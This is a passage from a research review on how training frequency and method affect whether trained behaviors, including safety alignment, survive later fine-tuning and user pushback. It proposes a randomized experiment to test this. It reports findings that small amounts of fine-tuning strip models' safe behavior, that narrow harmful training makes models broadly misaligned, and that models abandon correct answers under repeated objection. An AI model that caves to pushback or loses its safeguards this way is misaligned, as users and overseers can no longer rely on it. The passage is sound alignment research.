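The drive is the pull of the new training data. c⁺ measures how concentrated the model's good responses are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words, given that the response will be good, so it is 1 if the model always uses the same word and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten. c⁻ is the same measure for bad responses. The values in the table are hypothetical and assume that c⁻ is 0.1 and there is no drive.

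| s | c⁺ | Rebound | Rebound × s(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.1 | −0.08 | −0.007 |
| 0.90 | 1 | −0.89 | −0.080 |
| 0.60 | 1 | −0.56 | −0.134 |
| 0.99 | 1 | −0.99 | −0.010 |

If two models start with the same baseline rate of a behavior, the one with a single stock response moves away from it about eleven times as fast as the one with ten responses. Huang, Chen and Dong varied the diversity of training data in safety experiments, and their results were consistent with this prediction. Diverse examples may therefore help a behavior survive later training, while many near-identical examples could make it easier to reverse.

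The formula doesn't fully explain the rebound. In the table, the model that starts at 0.99 loses the behavior more slowly than the one at 0.90, because s(1 − s) shrinks as s approaches 1. Under the formula, more training would speed up the reversal only if it narrowed the model's responses, or if the model started well below certainty. Ji and colleagues' larger doses may have narrowed the responses, but their paper doesn't report a test of this.

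Huang, Chen and Dong also found that a model that had lost a trained behavior relearned it faster than it had first learned it. This held for safety, for sentiment, and for models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. Some effect of the earlier training can therefore remain in a model's weights even after its behavior changes.

### Frequent facts are harder to unlearn

The clearest evidence that models better retain what they saw more often in training comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove chosen information from a trained model. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. The biographies of one group of people appeared ten times as often as those of another. By the end of training, before any unlearning, the models answered about 80% of questions correctly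 for both groups.

The researchers then used gradient ascent, which trains a model to make chosen answers less likely, on questions about facts such as a person's employer. In the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, accuracy on these questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete a sentence from a biography, its accuracy stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent group. This advantage appeared at all four model sizes and with a second method based on preference training.

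Refusal training was the exception because it caused little loss for frequency to prevent. After the researchers trained models to answer "I don't know", the models could still complete at least 98% of the biography sentences for both groups. The training changed how the models answered questions, but they retained almost all the facts.

Krishnan and colleagues found that OLMo 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, similarly lost rarer facts faster. They measured rarity by counting how often pairs such as a book and its author appeared near each other in the model's training text, and compared groups whose typical counts differed by a factor of at least 100.

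In the controlled experiment, the extra copies of each biography used newly drawn sentence templates, so the wording became more varied as frequency increased. Equal accuracy on questions also doesn't guarantee equal confidence. Still, this experiment comes closer than the other studies to varying frequency while keeping the baseline rate about the same.

The result may be compatible with the rebound. More frequent training made little difference to how fast the models stopped answering the questions. Its advantage appeared only in a different test of the same facts, whereas Ji and colleagues measured only the behavior they had trained and then reversed. Frequent training could leave more knowledge in the weights without making the visible behavior last longer.

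Unlearning also affects pretrained knowledge less than knowledge added later. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares the two in models that process both images and text. Fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply during the first pass through the unlearning data, while pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. This may be because the model saw the pretrained knowledge more often, but that knowledge also has more connections to other things the model has learned.

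### Forgetting that a little retraining reverses

A model can quickly lose a behavior even after extensive training. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then trained it to answer questions about them. When they began training it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

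To test whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% early in retraining and was still 96% at the end. The retraining didn't include the tested facts, so the model must have kept them. They call this spurious forgetting, and conclude that the model had lost its ability to apply what it knew to the task. In a separate test, a small amount of fine-tuning removed a chat model's safe behavior, and training on ten examples of refusing restored it to about 99%.

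Palit and colleagues found that old facts can even return without any retraining on them. They pretrained a small model on two groups of invented people whose attributes came from separate lists, so the two groups shared no hometowns, for example. They then trained it on new people whose attributes came from the second list. The model's recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as it learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

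The collapse happened because questions about the same attribute resemble one another, so training on the new facts shifted the model's internal representations of all the old facts in a common direction, toward the new answers. When the researchers subtracted this average shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The shared shift keeps the model from producing the old facts but doesn't erase them. The slow decline comes from changes specific to each fact.

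In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, old facts came back when the new facts were random details about invented people, but not when they were the makers of real products. The product facts may have prevented recovery because a product's type helps predict its maker, so the shared shift stayed useful. Even with the product facts, removing the largest single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts.

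A shared shift lowers the scores of all old answers to a given kind of question by about the same amount. If training an answer more often gives it a larger lead, that answer should survive a shift that hides one trained less often. Palit and colleagues didn't vary how often the model was trained on the old facts, so this is still a prediction. Their results also show that testing a model at only one point in later training can be misleading, because a fact that seems lost may soon return.

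### The method of later training

How much a model forgets also depends on how developers train it next. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning. When their scores on the new task were similar, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier performance on six unrelated benchmarks, while the models trained with SFT lost a substantial amount.

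The difference comes from which answers the model learns. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in one wording 60% of the time, a correct answer in another wording 20% of the time, and a wrong answer 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct wordings, so the model might end up using them 75% and 25% of the time, keeping their original ratio. SFT on examples that all use the second wording would make the model use that wording 100% of the time. Both models are now always right, but the SFT model has changed much more.

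Shenfeld and colleagues measured this change on prompts from the new task, using the KL divergence, which compares the new model's probabilities with the original's. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the image experiment. When the researchers chose SFT answers that kept the divergence as small as possible, SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning did.

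Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two of their retention tests covered safety. SFT still caused considerable forgetting when the model had written the answers before training began, but substantially less when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This fits Huang and Cai's finding that reinforcement learning directly from a base model preserved more of that model's pattern of yielding.

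The choice of examples matters too, even with SFT. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ranked about 15,000 harmless instruction examples by gradient size and trained models on 3,000 of them. They measured how much they could randomly change a model's weights before its safe behavior failed, and compared this margin with the original model's.

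| Examples used | Qwen 2.5 7B, margin kept | Llama 3.1 8B, margin kept |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.6% | 78.0% |
| Gradients near the median | 83.4% | 87.6% |

Tasks with very short answers, where the aligned model would have written more, typically produced large gradients. Training on these tasks also moved the models closer to their pretrained versions. Bach and colleagues interpret this as elasticity, but the short answers may just resemble what a pretrained model writes.

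All of these experiments keep the earlier training fixed and vary what comes afterward, so they can't show whether training a behavior more often helps it survive. They do show that any test of this question must use the same later training for every behavior it compares. Otherwise, a rarely trained behavior could outlast a common one just because its later training was gentler.

### Alignment data early or late in pretraining

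Tice and colleagues varied when models first read about well-behaved AI systems. One model read about 5.5 billion tokens of such documents throughout pretraining. Another read 500 million tokens of them in a short additional stage at the end. After the same SFT and DPO, the first model chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%. The first model had read eleven times as much of this data, but its rate was only two percentage points lower. The second model had read the documents more recently, which may have made up for the smaller amount.

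Pretraining on documents about badly behaved AI systems had slightly raised the rate of misaligned choices, but after SFT and DPO, the model trained on them throughout pretraining made such choices less often than the baseline model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. As with the rebound, extra training on a disposition didn't make it more durable.

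The effect of the documents about good behavior persisted through harmless fine-tuning, but the documents didn't prevent models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful data.

### Does resistance to training predict resistance to pushback?

The closest study to a joint test is OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), in which two models received the same amount of reinforcement learning. For one model, 5% of the data rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution in realistic conversations. That model scored 0.607 on a test of these traits, compared with 0.406 for the other.

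The researchers then used prompts to try to steer both models toward harmful behavior. They also fine-tuned the models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model with the trait training resisted the prompts better and lost less of its good behavior after the fine-tuning.

However, a prompt that steers a model toward harm is different from a user who disputes its answers turn after turn. The share of trait data was also fixed at 5%, so the experiment didn't test the effect of using more or less of it. With only two models to compare, the two improvements could have separate causes, and Jagadeesh and colleagues say further work is needed to isolate them.

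No study found so far has varied how often models are trained on a behavior and then measured both their resistance to later training and their resistance to user pushback, so the link between the two is untested. Yao and colleagues compared base models with their further-trained versions and found that the models had become less willing to defend answers that survived the later training, which gives some reason to doubt that the link is close.

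## An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers would have to set training frequency at random to test whether frequency itself makes a disposition more resistant to pushback. In existing models, developers write more examples of the behaviors they care about, and common facts differ from rare ones in many other ways. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem for memorization research in *Hubble*, since a model may reproduce a sentence because it appeared often or because it is simple. They inserted each text into the pretraining data a random number of times, from 0 to 256. Researchers could likewise randomize the number of examples of each disposition in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then have a simulated user argue with the model.

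### The dispositions and their training examples

The experiment needs dispositions that a model has little reason to accept or reject beforehand, because Slocum and colleagues found that a false fact's prior plausibility strongly affected how well they could implant it. For example, a model could learn to recommend opening a boiled egg at the large end, to list colors in alphabetical order, or to state that an invented village has three wells. Each disposition has an alternative (the small end, reverse order, four wells), and a coin toss decides which of the two the model learns. Any slight preference the model already had is then as likely to help the training as to hinder it.

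A suitable design has 48 dispositions and varies three factors.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Training frequency | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 distinct examples |
| Coverage | 2 or 50 kinds of situation |
| Pressure examples | None, or a tenth of the examples |

These combine into 12 cells (3 × 2 × 2). Before training, researchers measure how strongly the model favors each of the 48 dispositions, sort them into four groups of 12 with similar strength, and randomly assign one member of each group to each cell. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar procedure for book excerpts. Its 12 groups of 2,810 excerpts appeared between 1 and 128 times in training, and a model could predict the groups about equally well beforehand.

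The experiment needs to vary frequency and coverage separately because more examples of one kind can make a model worse at another. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, into training data in multiple-choice format. As the number of copies rose, the model's accuracy on the same questions in fill-in-the-blank format fell.

The wording of the training examples should vary too. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?" and it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They attribute such failures to accidental patterns in training data, such as a phrasing that appears mostly with one type of response. If most examples of a disposition shared a phrasing, the model might hold to that disposition only when a user wrote that way.

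Pressure examples take at least two turns, so the other dispositions should get the same share of two-turn conversations, with a harmless follow-up question in place of the objection. Otherwise, any benefit from the pressure examples could come from practice at longer conversations rather than practice at resisting pushback.

### Keeping everything else equal

The 48 dispositions need 177,600 examples. Ordinary instruction data can bring the total to 2 million, close to the 2,152,112 prompts in the SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct. The total should stay the same in every run because the effect of an example depends on how much other data the model trains on. Wei and colleagues' larger model, for example, memorized most inserted texts less well when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion, with the same number of copies.

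Wei and colleagues found that timing also affects memorization. The finished model hadn't memorized texts inserted only in the first quarter of pretraining, and texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout. Researchers should therefore spread each disposition's examples evenly and end with a block of filler, so that the most frequent dispositions aren't also the most recent. They also need to remove any filler that displays one of the dispositions or its opposite.

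All 48 dispositions can share a training run, which saves money and gives them the same surrounding data. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, combined ten experiments in one pretraining run of 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the data, and reproduced the results of five earlier studies. To check whether the experiments interfered, they took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on one experiment's data, and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no sign of interference but warn against combining experiments on similar behaviors. When they applied the same check to benchmarks, training on the answers to an easy science test raised accuracy on a harder one by 6.2 percentage points.

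The main danger here comes from the pressure examples, because a model that learns to defend its advice about eggs may become firmer about everything. If half the dispositions had pressure examples, a run would contain 8,880 of them, and a few hundred were enough to change some models' resistance in earlier studies. The design therefore needs mixed runs, in which half the dispositions have pressure examples, and runs in which none do, which give the cleanest estimate of the effect of frequency. If dispositions without pressure examples resist pushback better in the mixed runs than in the other runs, the resistance has spread. Wei and colleagues made a similar check by training models with only one of their three categories of inserted text.

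Researchers would train each kind of run three times, varying the frequencies so that each disposition gets 100 examples in one run, 1,000 in another and 10,000 in the third. They could then compare the same disposition at all three frequencies. A seventh run, trained only on filler, would show how often the model displays each disposition without training on it.

### What each explanation predicts

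The table shows how resistant the dispositions in each cell should be if only one of the four candidate predictors matters.

| Examples | Situations | Pressure examples | If frequency matters | If coverage matters | If pressure examples matter | If fit matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0 | Low | Low | Low | Equal |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | Low | Low | High | Equal |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | Low | High | Low | Equal |
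| 100 | 50 | 10 | Low | High | High | Equal |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0 | Medium | Low | Low | Equal |
| 1,000 | 2 | 100 | Medium | Low | High | Equal |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 | Medium | High | Low | Equal |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 | Medium | High | High | Equal |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0 | High | Low | Low | Equal |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1,000 | High | Low | High | Equal |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0 | High | High | Low | Equal |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 | High | High | High | Equal |

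The clearest contrast is between a disposition trained on 10,000 examples from two situations, with no pressure examples, and one trained on 100 examples from fifty situations, with ten pressure examples. The first should last longer if frequency matters most, and collapse sooner if coverage or pressure examples matter most. If fit matters most, the cells should not differ on average, because the design distributes fit evenly across them, but within each cell the dispositions the model already leaned toward should last longest.

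Several predictors could matter at once, and the effect of one could depend on another. If frequency helps only when coverage is broad, the gap between 100 and 10,000 examples will be larger in the rows with fifty situations. When a tenth of the examples involve pressure, the number of pressure examples also rises with frequency. To help separate these two effects, researchers could add a cell with 10,000 examples, of which only 100 involve pressure, and compare it with the cell that has 1,000 examples and the same 100 pressure examples.

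The Bayesian account also predicts that training a behavior more often will raise its starting log-odds without changing how far each objection moves them. Pressure examples should mainly reduce the effect of each objection.

### Equal baselines and the problem with adjustment

More frequent training will probably raise the baseline rate, so some of the runs should try to equalize it. Bordt and Pawelczyk did something partly similar. Every 1,000 training steps, their program measured the probability the model assigned to certain invented facts and changed how often the facts appeared, to keep that probability near a target of 0.08. It ended at 0.05. This experiment tests frequency, so the program would have to adjust something else, such as how much each example counts in the loss. The 10,000 examples of one disposition could then produce the same starting log-odds as 100 examples of another.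 However, this would also make each of the 10,000 examples weaker, so these runs would answer a narrower question.

The alternative, letting baselines differ and adjusting for them statistically, can hide a real effect. Suppose a disposition has a starting probability of 0.90 after 1,000 training examples and 0.99 after 10,000. If each objection subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds, as in the earlier worked example, the extra training roughly doubles how long the disposition lasts, from 4.4 turns to 9.2. An analysis that adjusts for the starting log-odds would find no effect of frequency, because the extra training acts only by raising the starting log-odds.

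Adjusting for the baseline can also introduce bias. A disposition that reaches a 95% baseline after only 100 examples was probably easier to learn than one that needed 10,000. Comparing the two at the same baseline undoes the random assignment and may make rare training look better than it is.

Keeping only the conversations that start well creates a similar problem. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) kept only those in which the model's first answer was correct, because it studied when models abandon a correct answer. In this experiment, the same rule would keep nearly every conversation about a disposition with 10,000 training examples, but perhaps only the easiest ones about a disposition with 100.

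Researchers should therefore report both results. The unadjusted comparison estimates the total effect of frequency, while the adjusted one suggests how much of that effect doesn't come from a higher starting point, though it depends on stronger assumptions. For some conversations, researchers should also write the model's first reply themselves, as in Huang and Cai's method, so that the model has the same visible answer to defend in each.

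### Measuring resistance

Each disposition should face four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Makes a remark that disputes nothing |
| Bare pushback | Repeats "Are you sure?" or a similar objection |
| Reasoned pushback | Gives a new argument for the opposite at every turn |
| Valid correction | Supplies evidence the model should accept |

The neutral conversations are necessary because answers change even without pressure. In *Jagged Judges*, nine models grading texts changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when researchers repeated the question or made trivial changes to the prompt. Bare and reasoned pushback need separate curves because their effects can differ as the conversation continues. In the same experiments, models facing three of the scripted objections kept about 80% of their verdicts and changed few more after the second turn. With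 a persuader that adapted its arguments, they kept about 80% after one turn but only about 50% after ten.

No outside fact makes an arbitrary disposition right or wrong, so the experiment has to define what counts as a valid correction. The system prompt could say that a handbook is authoritative, and the user could then quote an entry that contradicts the trained answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built a similar test, in which the model should keep its answer in half the cases and change it in the other half.

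For each cell, researchers can plot a survival curve, which shows the share of conversations that haven't collapsed by each turn. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies the survival rates of successive turns:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here n is the number of conversations still going at a turn and d is the number that collapse at that turn. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations collapse at turn 1 and 18 of the remaining 90 at turn 2. A technical fault then ends two more conversations, and 7 of the remaining 70 collapse at turn 3. The estimated survival is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%. The method includes the two interrupted conversations in n until they stop but never in d, and it does the same with conversations that finish the last turn without collapsing. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applied this method to safety failures over ten turns, counting a failure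 when a reply's safety score fell below a threshold.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a way to estimate the effect of each factor. It models the hazard, which is the chance of failing at a turn after surviving all the earlier ones. Adapted to this experiment, the equation would be

log-odds of collapse at turn t = turn effect + frequency effect + coverage effect + pressure-example effect

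The same work reports the average number of steps survived up to a limit, which is easier to interpret. In the example above, this average is 1 + 0.9 + 0.72 = 2.62 turns out of a possible 3.

This equation assumes that frequency changes the odds of collapse by the same factor at every turn, which may be wrong. Li and colleagues tested a similar assumption on nine language models facing up to eight hostile follow-ups, and found it clearly failed for abrupt changes between one user message and the next. Statistical models that let a predictor stretch or shorten the time to failure had an average prediction error of about 0.18, compared with 0.34 for those that assumed a constant effect. Part of this advantage may be artificial, because the better models used summaries of whole conversations, and longer conversations accumulate more changes. Researchers can avoid this problem by using only predictors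 known before the conversation begins, such as the number of training examples.

A survival curve alone doesn't distinguish a high starting point from a shallow slope. After each turn, researchers can therefore make a copy of the conversation, ask the copy to choose between the disposition and its opposite, and record the log-odds. They then fit a line for each disposition:

log-odds after t turns = b − s × t

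The starting point is b and the slope is s. If the points follow a curve, a third term can account for later objections having less effect. Researchers should estimate b and s from different conversations, because a chance error that makes the start look too high would also make the decline look too steep.

The last test comes after further fine-tuning on unrelated data. All the dispositions in a run are in the same model, so they go through the same later training. Researchers should repeat the baseline and pushback tests at several points, because a disposition that seems lost can return. The results would show whether the dispositions that best survive later training also hold up best under pushback.

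### How many dispositions and conversations

Suppose the experiment should be able to distinguish a 50% collapse rate from a 40% one. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the number of independent conversations needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so each arm needs about 390.

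Scoring errors increase the number of conversations needed. The judge used by Tang and colleagues disagreed with a human annotator about 12% of the time. If a judge misclassified 12% of conversations in each direction, true rates of 50% and 40% would appear as 50% and 42.4%, and each arm would need about 670 conversations. This is a good reason to choose dispositions that a program can score, such as whether the model recommends the large end or the small end.

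The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent, but conversations about the same disposition tend to end the same way. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. If k dispositions have m conversations each, they provide as much information as

k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent conversations. The table assumes that ρ is 0.1, which at an average collapse rate of 50% means that the dispositions' true rates have a standard deviation of about 16 points.

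| Dispositions per arm | Conversations about each | Total | Equivalent independent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 37 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 16 | 50 | 800 | 136 |
| 48 | 50 | 2,400 | 407 |

With only four dispositions, running ten times as many conversations would add little information about how other dispositions behave. Any number of conversations would give no more information about them than k/ρ = 40 independent ones. The extra conversations would mainly make the estimated collapse rate more precise for the four dispositions in the experiment.

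A single run has only 16 dispositions at each frequency, which is too few. Rotating the frequencies over three runs puts all 48 dispositions at every frequency, and 50 conversations about each disposition are then enough. The figure of 407 is conservative, because comparing each disposition with itself at different frequencies cancels out many of its peculiarities. Six runs, each with four kinds of conversation, would need 57,600 conversations, or up to 1.44 million replies if each conversation could last 25 turns.

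The design is less precise about the effect of coverage, because each disposition has the same coverage in every run. Half of the dispositions have pressure examples in the mixed runs but not in the others, so researchers can compare each of these dispositions with itself across runs. However, that comparison also includes any resistance that spread from other dispositions' pressure examples. The design is also less precise about whether one factor's effect depends on another factor, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many observations as detecting a single effect of the same size.

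### A cheaper study of existing models

Researchers could get weaker evidence without training anything, by counting examples in the published post-training data of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 or SmolLM3. Yang and colleagues scored training data from every stage after pretraining in all three, so a study on this scale is feasible. For several dozen dispositions, researchers would count the examples, run the same pushback tests on the released models, and fit an equation such as

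log-odds of collapse = a + b₁ × log₁₀(1 + examples) + b₂ × coverage + b₃ × log₁₀(1 + pressure examples) + b₄ × fit + model effect

If b₁ were −0.3, ten times as many examples would lower a collapse rate of 50% to about 43%.

The prompt counts vary enough for such a study. The next table lists the number of prompts for two kinds of disposition, from data published by Ettinger and colleagues and in *Tulu 3* (2024). The hardcoded prompts cover topics such as the model's identity.

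| | Hardcoded prompts | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT | 69 | 110,295 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, preference training | 0 | 26,671 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | 240 | 110,983 |
| Tülu 3, preference training | 0 | 63,695 |

Even these counts need interpretation. Tülu's 240 hardcoded examples come from only 24 distinct prompts. Olmo 3 Instruct started from a model that had already been through SFT for Olmo 3 Think, so a full count has to include that data.

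Most dispositions don't have a labeled dataset, so a classifier would have to find the examples. Even a classifier that wrongly flags only one example in a thousand would produce about 2,150 false matches in Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT data. For a disposition with 69 real examples, the count would be about 32 times too high, so a more careful model or a person would need to check the matches. Murray and colleagues' TURF, a tool that traces a model's behavior to patterns in Tülu 3's SFT data, could help find relevant examples that don't mention the disposition directly.

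The largest confound is that developers choose what to train, so the behaviors with the most examples probably also get broader coverage, more pressure examples and more preference training. The equation can adjust for these only if the counts are accurate and the predictors don't always rise together. Developers may also add examples where a model is weak, which would make frequent training look less effective than it is.

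Pretraining is another confound. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, that model was pretrained on 11.2 trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, which could contain many examples of a disposition that is rare in its SFT data. Nobody outside Meta can count such examples for Tülu 3, because the pretraining data of its base model, Llama 3.1, aren't public. The models also aren't independent tests. Olmo 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 use prompts from the same three safety datasets, in nearly equal numbers during SFT, so comparing the two reveals little about the effect of safety data.

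A small intervention would remove much of this uncertainty. Researchers could take the published SFT data, choose half of the counted dispositions at random, replace nine-tenths of their examples with filler, and repeat the SFT. If the chosen dispositions then collapsed sooner than the others, relative to the original model, the removed examples must have contributed to resistance. The result wouldn't show whether the number of examples, their variety, or the objections in them had mattered.
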